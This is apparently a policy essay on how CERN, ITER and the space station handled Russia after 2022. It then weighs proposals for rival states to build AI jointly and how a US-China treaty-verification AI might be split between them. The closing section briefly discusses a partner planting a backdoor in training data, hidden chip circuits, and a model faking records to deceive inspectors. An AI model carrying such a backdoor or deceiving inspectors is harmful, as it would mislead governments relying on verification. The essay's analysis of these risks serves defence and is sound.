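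The CERN Council was able to end its cooperation agreement with Russia without breaching it. CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the Russian agreement expire, and it ended on 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) said it would keep working with Russian scientists employed outside Russia. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (World Nuclear News, 2024).

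The break cost CERN fairly little compared with its annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs. Its partners had to cover the 2.3 million francs a year that Russia would have paid towards running the experiments, and 50 million francs' worth of parts that it had promised for upgrades. Joachim Mnich, the director for research and computing, told Physics Today that in most cases colleagues had managed to take over the Russians' tasks and knowledge, though he said science might suffer in places. Those colleagues had more than two years to make the transition. CERN also kept everything Russia had already delivered, including detector parts made from more than a million brass shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stored since the Second World War.

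CERN's break with Russia was harder on individual scientists. About 90 were able to stay at CERN because they found new employers in Europe or the United States. Some of them had signed statements against the Russian government, which made it dangerous for them to go home. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses.

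CERN kept one tie, its agreement with the Dubna institute, an international organisation with 16 member countries. In June 2024 the Council considered ending it too, but the proposal did not get the required two-thirds majority. According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, only Hungary clearly opposed the proposal, but many countries abstained. The abstentions helped to preserve the agreement because it renewed by default, and another five-year term began in January 2025. Dubna's scientists still take part in CERN's work, but the restrictions of March 2022 also apply to them, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*.

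Critics think the exception makes little sense. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's detectors, told Physics Today that nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees were Russian. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) describes the institute's ties to Dubna's arms factories, which make cruise missiles and drones. The institute and the factories have sat on a joint board to develop the town since the early 1990s, and they cooperate on training. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025. CERN's spokesperson, Arnaud Marsollier, told Swissinfo that CERN does only peaceful research and that its relations with Dubna are now symbolic. If so, CERN gains little from them beyond an open channel to Russian physicists, which is the main reason defenders of the exception give for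 keeping them.

### ITER keeps Russia

The European Union shut Russia out of its main research programmes but went on building the ITER reactor with it in the south of France. In November 2022, nine months into the war, a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across left St Petersburg for ITER by ship. Russia is responsible for 25 of the reactor's systems and continues to deliver them on time despite sanctions, according to *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社.

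Russia remains in ITER partly for a legal reason. A member may leave, but the others cannot expel it (Andersen, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, 2026). Several members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to phase out its dependence on Russia in ITER, since fusion could become strategically important. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) calls this a dilemma for Brussels.

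ITER's ties with Russia have nevertheless grown closer. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute on research, training and information exchange, and in July Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the site. In early December the institute's head, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said Russia and ITER had agreed that Russia would take up several management posts. ITER's Council decides on senior appointments, so the other members would have to accept at least the most senior of these posts.

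That same week Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said the project was impossible without Russia. He was expecting Russia to deliver parts of the reactor's inner wall, instruments, and gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with microwaves. If they did not arrive, "we will get stuck, we will stop", he said, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026).

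Bécoulet was speaking at a conference in St Petersburg, so he was unlikely to play down his hosts' importance. His claim that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies is true of the specific items on order. But Japan and Europe also make gyrotrons for ITER, and China and Europe make panels for the inner wall. With enough time and money, other members could probably replace much of the Russian share. They would first have to set up production and test the new parts, which they have good reason to avoid because the project is already nearly two decades late.

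### Threats and seat swaps on the space station

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. The threat relied on the station's need for Russian engines. Rogozin claimed that Russia faced none of the risk because the station did not fly over it, but the station passes over parts of southern Russia and had cosmonauts on board.

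In July 2022 Rogozin's successor, Yury Borisov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024. NASA said it had received no formal notice. By September Borisov thought it very likely that Russia would stay until 2028, because crewed flights would be hard to restart after a long gap.

In the same month as Borisov's announcement, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. Each crewed Soyuz flight to the station takes an American, and each regular SpaceX Dragon crew flight takes a Russian. The station needs at least one person from each country on board to run its two segments, as SpacePolicyOnline explains in *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). If a fault grounded one spacecraft, the other would still bring up someone trained for each segment.

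The two agencies have renewed the arrangement several times. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, travelled to the Baikonur launch site in July 2026 and agreed with the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, to continue the seat swaps and keep the station running until 2030. Russia had previously committed only to 2028. They signed no documents at the time, according to Звезда's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026), but NASA confirmed Bakanov's account. In November a NASA spokesman again confirmed that the agencies had renewed the swaps, Lenta.ru reported.

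Russia may stay even longer. Its first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said in October 2026 that Moscow was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*. When the war began, Russia had committed only until 2024, so it has agreed to at least six more years since threatening to let the station fall.

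| | CERN | ITER | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could others replace Russia?** | Mostly, given two years | Partly, after a long delay | Not quickly |
| **Was Russia a member?** | No, an observer with a cooperation agreement | Yes | Yes |
| **What did the rules allow?** | CERN could let the agreement lapse | Russia could leave, but the others could not expel it | Russia could leave, but the others could not expel it |
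| **What would a break have cost?** | CERN did break: about 2.3 million francs a year, 50 million in parts, and expertise | Missing parts and further delay | Possibly the station, with people on board |

### The rules for leaving

A partner can leave the space station at any time by giving at least a year's written notice. The partners must then try to agree on the terms of withdrawal before the year is up. A year would be far too short to replace Russia's engines, as NASA's abandoned propulsion module showed. But because notice is required, the other partners can tell a threat to leave from a decision to leave, and Russia has never given notice.

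ITER's agreement is much stricter. No member could withdraw until October 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect, and Europe, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that gives notice stays until the end of the following financial year and still owes its full share of the construction cost. A member that leaves once the reactor is running must also help pay to dismantle it. Leaving therefore saves a member very little money. Under the agreement, the EU has been unable to expel Russia or withdraw since 2022.

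CERN's members had to wait seven years before they could leave, and two-thirds of them can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Neither rule applied to Russia, whose agreement with CERN required much less of both sides.

These rules work partly because a country that leaves cannot take the shared machine with it. Russia could stop sending parts to ITER, but it could not remove the reactor from France. A partner leaving an AI project could take a complete copy of the weights while the other partner kept one, and the two would no longer control the model jointly.

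### Earlier ruptures

The United States left ITER once without a quarrel with its partners. By 1998 engineers had designed a reactor that would cost roughly $10 billion. Congress doubted it was worth the money and ended American participation when the design agreement ran out. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return.

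ITER's other members could manage without the United States because construction had not started. They lost American money and expertise, but they did not have to replace American parts in a half-built machine. The 2006 treaty made it harder for the United States to leave again, but it did not guarantee American funding. For 2008, when the treaty did not yet allow any member to withdraw, Congress cut almost all of the $160 million that the Bush administration had requested for ITER.

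Russian organisations were suspected of helping Iran to develop missiles, and Congress threatened the space station partnership by trying to punish Russia for it. The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 restricted payments to Russia's space agency for work on the station. The president could lift the restriction by certifying, among other things, that Russia was opposing such help. Russia had originally been invited to join the station partly to discourage sales of missile technology.

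At first the law made little difference to crew flights, because Russia owed NASA seats on Soyuz under an older barter deal. But the deal was due to run out in 2006, and NASA planned to retire the space shuttle. Without an exemption, the United States would soon have had no way to send its astronauts to a station it had largely paid for. Congress granted the exemption in 2005 and later extended it several times.

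So dependence kept the partnership going, but it also weakened a penalty for spreading missile technology. This is a serious drawback of using mutual dependence to hold an AI project together. A government that could not do without its partner might be slow to act if the finished AI reported that the partner had broken a treaty.

Congress was much less flexible with China. China expressed interest in joining the station in 2007, and in 2010 the head of the European Space Agency said he was ready to propose inviting China. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, who was concerned about espionage and human rights. The amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, or with Chinese-owned companies, without specific permission from Congress. Later versions allow some exchanges if NASA certifies that they carry no risk of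 passing on sensitive technology. Congress has renewed the ban every year.

China launched its first small space laboratory in September 2011 and has had crews on a larger station, Tiangong, since 2021. It had been planning a station since 1992, so the amendment did not cause this. Congress made exceptions for Russia because NASA needed seats on Soyuz. NASA needed nothing comparable from China, and the amendment prevented that kind of dependence from developing between the two countries.

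### Testing the codependence argument

In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach argues that cooperation on the station lasted mainly because "the project was designed for codependence". Russia supplied the engines and the United States the power, and both had to supply trained people. Roach adds that astronauts and ground staff came to think of themselves as one team, and that so much had gone into the project that breaking it up would have cost too much. He offers the station as a model for scientific projects between the United States and China.

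The dependence was real, but the partners planned less of it than Roach suggests. Much of it came from using hardware they already had, and NASA tried to escape it when Zvezda was late. The seat swaps are a better example of deliberate mutual dependence. By 2022 the United States and Russia could each launch their own crews, but they still chose to rely on each other as insurance.

Codependence fits what happened in 2022 well, since CERN could replace Russia and the space station's other partners could not. Legal status fits just as well, since Russia was a full partner in ITER and the station, which kept it, but only an observer at CERN, which did not. These three cases alone cannot show which mattered more.

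Two other projects help to separate the effects of dependence and formal membership. In 2022 the European Space Agency was about to send a rover to Mars on a Russian rocket, with a Russian platform to land it. Europe had no replacement for either but still ended the cooperation and postponed the launch until at least 2028, so dependence was not enough to save that partnership. Formal membership was not enough at FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt. Russia was a founding shareholder and had promised important components, but Germany froze scientific cooperation and the builders had to look for other suppliers.

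The station differs from the other projects because a break would have quickly hurt both sides. The Mars rover could be stored for six years, but the station had Americans and Russians on board and could not go without engines while new ones were built. This supports a narrower version of Roach's argument, in which dependence protects a partnership when a break would soon damage something both sides are already using.

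ITER doesn't fit even this version. Nobody is using the reactor yet, and losing Russia would mean delay and expense, much as it did for the rover. The law probably mattered more here. Europe's space agency could stop working with Russia on Mars on its own, and Germany, as FAIR's host and main funder, could do much the same. ITER's host had no power to remove Russia, and changing the rules would have required the agreement of members such as China and India, which had not joined the sanctions.

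Sunk cost is a weaker explanation. Roach uses it to explain why the United States bought Soyuz seats after the shuttle retired instead of abandoning the station. But money already spent is no reason to continue unless the project still has something to offer. In 2011 the United States had a newly completed laboratory that it could use for many more years, which was reason enough to pay for the seats. When it left ITER in the late 1990s, it had spent years on the design but had no reactor to lose. CERN ended its agreement with Russia despite more than half a century of cooperation.

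Each side's own interest explains more of why the partners stayed. Without the station, Russian cosmonauts would have had nowhere to go until Russia built a station of its own, and the United States would have lost its only orbital laboratory before private companies had built others. At ITER, Russia gained a domestic industry in superconducting materials, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Codependence is part of this explanation, because it is one reason staying was in each side's interest, but it may stop being one if either side finds a substitute.

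Roach's claim that working together left the project "free of nationalistic biases" has the weakest evidence. Russian officials and media had already accused an American astronaut of drilling a hole in a Soyuz. In July 2022 three cosmonauts on the station posed with the flags of the Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked them. The crews may well be friends, as Roach says, but the station kept running even while their governments and agencies were openly hostile.

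### Whether cooperation reduced rivalry

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while its cosmonauts were sharing the International Space Station with Americans. After Crimea, NASA suspended most other contact with Russia but exempted the station, and cooperation since then has mostly been limited to it. Plans for wider cooperation, including a possible Russian role in NASA's Artemis Moon programme, have failed, and Roscosmos is working with China on a lunar mission instead, according to The Journal (2026). Il Foglio's *Peace in space, earthly problems* (2026) complained that Washington and Moscow were carrying on in orbit as if nothing were wrong.

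Vesti reported that Falkov called ITER a "unique space of trust" when he visited. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, since ITER is one of the few large Western-hosted projects that still welcome it. Even if the engineers trust one another, there is little sign that their trust has spread to their governments.

No one can know how relations would have gone without these projects. They may have prevented harm that nobody noticed, for example by keeping Russian rocket engineers in civilian jobs in the 1990s. But Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act because it thought Russian missile technology was still reaching Iran several years after Russia joined the station. On the whole, cooperation seems to have survived the rivalry but not reduced it much.

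It did give the two sides a place to settle smaller problems. When Isaacman and Bakanov met at Baikonur, they also agreed to coordinate their satellites more closely to avoid collisions. Isaacman said they had discussed common technical standards for the separate stations the two countries may build next, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Such standards might let one country's spacecraft dock at the other's station, as the Apollo and Soyuz engineers had hoped in the 1970s.

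## Proposals for an AI built by rival states

Proposals for states to build AI together, many of them called a "CERN for AI", differ mainly in who would build it. Some would have American and Chinese researchers share one laboratory. Others would make an international laboratory the only legal developer of advanced AI, and the European versions would start without the United States or China. Most plans aim to spread the power that AI brings or to make AI safer, and would produce an AI that could judge between rivals only as a by-product, if at all.

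### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib make the most direct case for the United States and China building AI together. They think the two countries are treating AI as a race whose winner could gain unassailable military dominance, so coming second might mean annihilation. The race is also dangerous before anyone wins it, because a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack while it still could.

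Disarmament is the usual way to end an arms race. Under the New START treaty, for example, the United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear forces. A government that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or health care instead. But Goldstein and Salib argue that governments can't make the same trade with AI, because the models with military uses are the same ones that would speed up science, cure diseases and create wealth. They therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". This is a good argument against giving up advanced AI altogether. It is weaker against a treaty that restricts only particular uses. Banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, for example, would not slow medical research.

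AI models also differ from missiles because they cost almost nothing to copy. If each country handed over its best model whenever it moved ahead, neither could win the race. But neither would believe the other's promise to share, since a government could secretly train a better model and hand over a worse one.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that stays the best in the world. As long as it does, each country knows that the other has nothing better. They suggest creating it by merging a leading AI company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay and hire the best researchers from both countries. Part of its purpose would be for these researchers to share ideas, as employees of competing companies do at Silicon Valley parties against their employers' wishes. Both governments would put their AI investment into the project,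 which could then acquire the world's largest stock of chips.

The laboratory would train one base model and fine-tune it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally, because even the best model is of little use to a country without the chips to run it.

The plan reduces the credibility problem but does not remove it, because a government that suspects its rival of hiding a better model could just as easily suspect it of hiding a better laboratory. A secret laboratory would have to compete with the joint one for chips, money and scientists, and colleagues might notice if a group of leading researchers stopped turning up. Even so, each government would probably want to inspect the other's data centres before putting most of its AI investment into a shared project.

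### How much compute would have to move

Goldstein and Salib give no figures for the equal split of compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, an equal split of their combined 90 per cent would give each country 45 per cent. The United States would have to give up 30 percentage points, or two-fifths of its compute, and China's share would triple.

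Chip counts for October 2025 give almost the same answer. Abecassis and colleagues measure each country's compute by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would provide the same computing power. By this measure the United States had 1,079,000 and China had 231,000. To make them equal, the United States would have to transfer half the difference:

(1,079,000 − 231,000) ÷ 2 = 424,000

Each country would then have 655,000. These figures are based on the research group Epoch AI's data on known supercomputers, which leaves out many machines, so the ratio between the two countries, about five to one, is more useful than the totals.

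The gap may have changed in the year since. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. Spending at that ratio, about three to one, would narrow the difference in compute over time if both sides could buy the same chips at the same price, but American export controls prevent that. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again just before the two countries' leaders met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

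China could catch up with the United States through new construction, without the United States shipping it existing chips. Starting from the October 2025 figures, China would need another 848,000 H100 equivalents, nearly four times what it had, even if the United States added none. American data centres could also run models on China's behalf, but Washington could switch them off in a crisis, when China would most want them.

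Goldstein and Salib's condition covers only the compute for running models, so the real transfer would be smaller. If each country used half its chips to run models, the United States would have to hand over about 212,000 H100 equivalents.

Goldstein and Salib also do not say how equal the split must be to keep the balance of power intact. They defend it by imagining a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival, but the actual gap was about five to one. If a gap of two to one were tolerable, moving about 206,000 H100 equivalents out of the full stock would be enough, roughly half as many as full equality requires.

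Even the smaller transfers would reverse a policy of keeping advanced chips away from China, so equal compute is perhaps the least likely part of the plan. An AI that only checked treaties could work without equal compute, because it could run in a single data centre that both sides guarded.

### Copying the space station

Roach wants the United States and China to take on large scientific projects together, including AI, quantum computing and fusion. He would rely on mutual dependence instead of equality, organising the projects so that neither country could easily continue alone.

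He starts from the science and technology agreement that Deng Xiaoping and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. In 2023 and 2024, the United States extended it for only six months at a time. The two governments signed a five-year extension in December 2024, but that extension leaves out private companies, universities and emerging technologies such as AI.

Roach would bring companies and universities back into the agreement and make it binding, without the need for renewal every five years. It would protect researchers from detention and exit bans, and set reciprocal rules for how each country treats the other's data. He also proposes three "tools of technology interdependence": joint infrastructure, shared datasets, and staff with credentials that both countries recognise.

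Shared datasets, specialist staff and joint infrastructure would not bind the partners equally well. Either country could copy a dataset before leaving and could eventually replace the staff. A data centre is harder to take, so the partnership would have to rely mainly on joint infrastructure. The space station's partners stayed together when a break would quickly have damaged something they were both using, but American and Chinese users of a joint AI could switch to their own countries' models the next day.

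A reader who replied to Roach's essay argued that the space station was a bounded project, while AI is also an industry, a military capability and a source of economic power. Washington increasingly treats dependence on China in such fields as a security risk, so an American official might see the codependence that Roach recommends as the best reason to reject his plan.

A joint AI with a narrow purpose would partly avoid this objection. If it only verified one treaty, neither country's economy or army would depend on it, and its builders could set limits on it much as the station's partners did. But losing it would also hurt the partners less, so it would do little to hold them together.

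### A single developer for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose to end the AI race by allowing only one institution in the world, MAGIC, to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. MAGIC's members would ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of compute.

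The proposal would limit each training run to 10²⁴ calculations. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block anything larger, check one another's enforcement, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The limit would have to fall as developers learned to get more from the same compute. Companies have since trained many models above it, so a ban at that level would now affect much of the existing industry.

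MAGIC would sit in a neutral place such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. The laboratory would first match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and would stop if it failed. Member states would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to begin with scientific breakthroughs, for example in medicine.

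The proposal explicitly leaves aside whether governments would agree to it. The compartments would also make it harder for rivals to trust the AI. They protect secrets by keeping each scientist from seeing most of the work, but a Chinese engineer who could see only one part of the model could not vouch for the rest.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, imagines a coalition that would grow more gradually. Companies and countries would cooperate first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, before combining their resources to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute weaker versions of it around the world.

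The United States would ideally lead the project from the start. Its closest intelligence allies would join early, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making chips. Brundage does not think the coalition could put off the question of China for long, because of China's strength in AI and Taiwan's importance to the chip supply. He sees a serious possibility that both countries would take part if the early work on security were effective and open enough.

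Brundage's method for getting started would suit rivals well. One company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, another might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent, so nobody would have to take a large risk at once. Members could also make pledges that took effect only when enough others had signed. These first steps would be small enough for either side to withstand their failure, just as CERN's exchange with the Soviet accelerator laboratory at Serpukhov was. But China has less reason to trust a project that the United States and its allies have already designed.

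### Plans that leave out the rivals

In Europe, a "CERN for AI" is usually proposed as a way to catch up. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for one, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work. The founders would be members of the European Union and the European Economic Area, with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The members would keep ultimate control, and lower tiers of membership would let other countries join later without access to the most sensitive technology.

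Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion of public money over its first three years. American companies expected to spend about nine times that amount on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The laboratory would aim to make AI that European hospitals and manufacturers could trust, and its research into how models work might also help people find backdoors.

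Abecassis and colleagues propose a wider partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have AI expertise but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. They fear that these countries will otherwise have to depend on foreign AI, whose owners could cut off access, or do without it and fall behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to only 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The European Union planned five data centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would considerably increase the bridge powers' computing power if all five were built. The partnership could also try to recruit researchers back from American companies, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

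Neither plan has rivals build an AI together, but each could produce one that both rivals would consider using, as they might accept a Swiss mediator. The bridge powers would like to be "trusted brokers", though by this Abecassis and colleagues mainly mean selling reliable AI to industry. China would have reason for doubt, because many likely members are American allies and the partnership's stated aims include protecting democratic values. It would want at least to inspect the model, and probably to help make it.

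| Plan | Who would build the AI | The United States and China | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint laboratory** | A merged American and Chinese company with state funding | Equal partners | Could continue, but must not get ahead |
| **Space station model** | Joint projects and research centres | Partners that depend on each other | Could continue |
| **MAGIC** | One international facility | Possible sponsors among many members | Banned above a compute limit |
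| **Growing coalition** | Companies and countries that pool resources in stages | The United States leads; China joins later | Smaller projects could continue |
| **European laboratory** | European states and close partners | Neither is a founder | Could continue |
| **Bridge-power partnership** | Mid-sized economies | Neither takes part | Could continue |

### Staying ahead of private companies

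A public laboratory might fall behind the companies it was supposed to lead. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that an international body devoted to AI safety would probably not control the most capable systems. It would depend on what companies chose to tell it, and this dependence might put off the researchers it needed. Large scientific projects also tend to run late, although adding chips to a data centre is much faster than digging a tunnel at CERN.

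Goldstein and Salib's plan would absorb two leading companies, and MAGIC would outlaw the competition. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the leading models while spending less. But they cite projections that the hardware and energy for a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, so a low budget may not be enough for long.

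How much this matters depends on the laboratory's purpose. Goldstein and Salib's plan fails as soon as someone else has a better model, because the balance of power depends on the joint laboratory having the best one. An AI that checks records against a treaty only has to be good at that job, so a model a year behind the best might be enough. But a treaty partner with a much stronger AI could use it to fake records well enough to fool the weaker one.

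### Concentrating power and speeding up AI

A laboratory with the world's best AI would give great power to whoever controlled it. Brundage accepts that a badly designed laboratory could make the concentration of power much worse, but argues that many people can share decisions about a technology even when one institution houses it, as CERN's members do. The most important decisions could require approval from a wide range of parties, and some could go to people chosen at random, who would have no company or country to protect.

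This answer works less well for Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, which would belong to two governments. They want to stop either superpower from dominating the other, but the arrangement might leave both able to dominate everyone else. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, objected to this kind of outcome in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

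Critics also worry that cooperation would make AI advance faster. Brundage expects this to happen once his coalition combines its resources. Chips used for safety research would switch to building more capable models, a single project would have more compute than any company has now, and researchers could combine discoveries their employers had kept secret from one another. He thinks the coalition's lead would make up for this, because developers who are far ahead have time to pause over a safety problem.

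Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to be more careful, since neither country would be cutting corners to beat the other. But their proposal requires the laboratory to remain the best in the world, and it can't both pause and stay ahead unless its lead is large or its competitors pause too. MAGIC solves this by banning competing development. Without a ban or a very large lead, merging two of the leading companies would probably speed up AI development more than it would increase caution.

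### Inspection as an alternative

In 2026 some supporters of international AI rules argued that a joint laboratory was a distraction. They preferred a treaty banning the most dangerous kinds of AI development, followed by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have called for something similar.

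The argument is that governments need the will and the means to enforce limits on AI more than they need research. A new public laboratory that tried to catch up with the companies would not restrain them. Merging all the leading developers and stopping everyone else might, but governments and company executives seem very unlikely to agree to it. A treaty could come sooner, and officials could work out the technical details afterwards, as they did when they strengthened the rules protecting the ozone layer. The nuclear example fits this order less well, because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps to enforce.

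Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a finished system is not enough, because an AI could become dangerous during training. Inspectors could watch the training too, but only if they had access to the data centres. MAGIC would also need inspectors to make sure that nobody was training a forbidden model elsewhere.

There is a strong case for putting inspection first if the aim is to make AI safer in the next few years. Inspection requires less trust than a merger and would be useful even if no one later built a joint laboratory. A neutral AI would still be needed, however, because human inspectors would see secrets. Brundage suggests using AI from a joint project to detect violations of arms agreements, so a jointly built AI might begin as a tool for inspectors.

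### What governments are doing

Governments have so far pursued talks and rules rather than building AI together. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Xinhua named China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, but not the United States. The organisation aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). China's foreign ministry had earlier described the proposal as a way to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries.

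American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps and the decision by Xi and President Donald Trump in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The two sides held its first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

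The leaders met in Washington later that month and agreed on the incident channel, but not on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be the most useful part for a joint AI, since the partners would have to agree on tests before they could accept the result. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who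 would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance called "minimum guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering. A joint laboratory or a body with power to inspect American data centres therefore looks unlikely for now.

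Smaller projects may have a better chance. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advises the American and Chinese governments not to rush into technical cooperation on military matters, where neither is ready to be open. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, he suggests pilot projects in fields such as disaster management and forecasting the spread of disease, and mentions that AI might support conflict mediation. A joint flood-forecasting model would give engineers from both countries practice in building an AI together. But it would be a poor test of their safeguards against sabotage, because neither government would gain much by rigging it.

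## Dividing the making of an AI between two rivals

An AI that helped to check an arms treaty would be a much harder test of safeguards against sabotage than one that forecasts floods, because each government could gain a great deal by rigging it. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit their mobile missile launchers. Each keeps maintenance logs, movement orders and factory records that would show how many launchers it has, but also where they go and how well they work. They build a model that compares these records with the treaty's limits and with what human inspectors saw on visits. The model labels each country's records as consistent with the treaty, inconsistent or unclear. The inspectors decide what to do next, and neither government sees the other's records.

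The job is narrow, but the partners would still have to agree at every stage on who does the work, what the other side may inspect and how much know-how each can safely reveal.

### From chips to updates

Either country could supply the chips and the data centre. American chips are more plentiful, but China has its own. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a system for training one model in several places and tests it on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centres, whereas a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips. Visiting engineers could count the chips, trace the cables and take samples away, but they could not rule out a hidden circuit among the billions of transistors on each chip. Using a chip reveals little about how to manufacture it, so the main leak would be experience in running a large cluster.

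Both countries would have to supply data. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data behind leading models is already public, and that expert labelling is the expensive part. Here the experts would be arms inspectors and missile officers, who would write fictional records, some honest and some doctored, and mark the correct answers. The other side could read every example, but would learn from them what a normal maintenance cycle looks like and which tricks the inspectors can spot.

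A partner could try to hide its training examples from its rival while still letting the model learn from them. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) describes a system in which one party supplies the data and others each train a segment of the model. The data owner adds noise and disguises the labels. This reduced the similarity between the real data and an attacker's reconstruction from 0.50 to 0.03. The system would suit a hospital better than a treaty partner, because a partner could plant a backdoor in examples that its rival can't read.

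Training code is the easiest part to inspect. Engineers from both countries could read it line by line and build the working program from it themselves. Sharing the code could also expose the most commercially valuable secrets, since companies compete partly through the settings and shortcuts that make training cheaper. The partners could avoid this by using only published code, but this would reduce performance somewhat.

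Whoever owns the data centre would probably run the pretraining. The other side could monitor it by logging the data used, saving the weights at intervals, and then rerunning a randomly chosen stretch to check that the result is the same. Google's system in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) already logs runs in enough detail for engineers to replay them exactly. Observers would also see how their rival recovers from failures during a long run.

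In post-training, the partners would have to turn the treaty into examples and rewards. They might disagree about whether a launcher under repair counts towards the limit, and they would have to settle the question even if the diplomats had left the wording vague. Both sides could inspect the examples, but that wouldn't show them everything the model had learned. This stage would expose each government's private reading of the treaty as well as its companies' training methods.

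Each side would want to write its own tests and keep them secret until the last moment. But a test shows the other side which kinds of cheating its author worries about. Tests for deliberately hidden behaviour are even harder to write.

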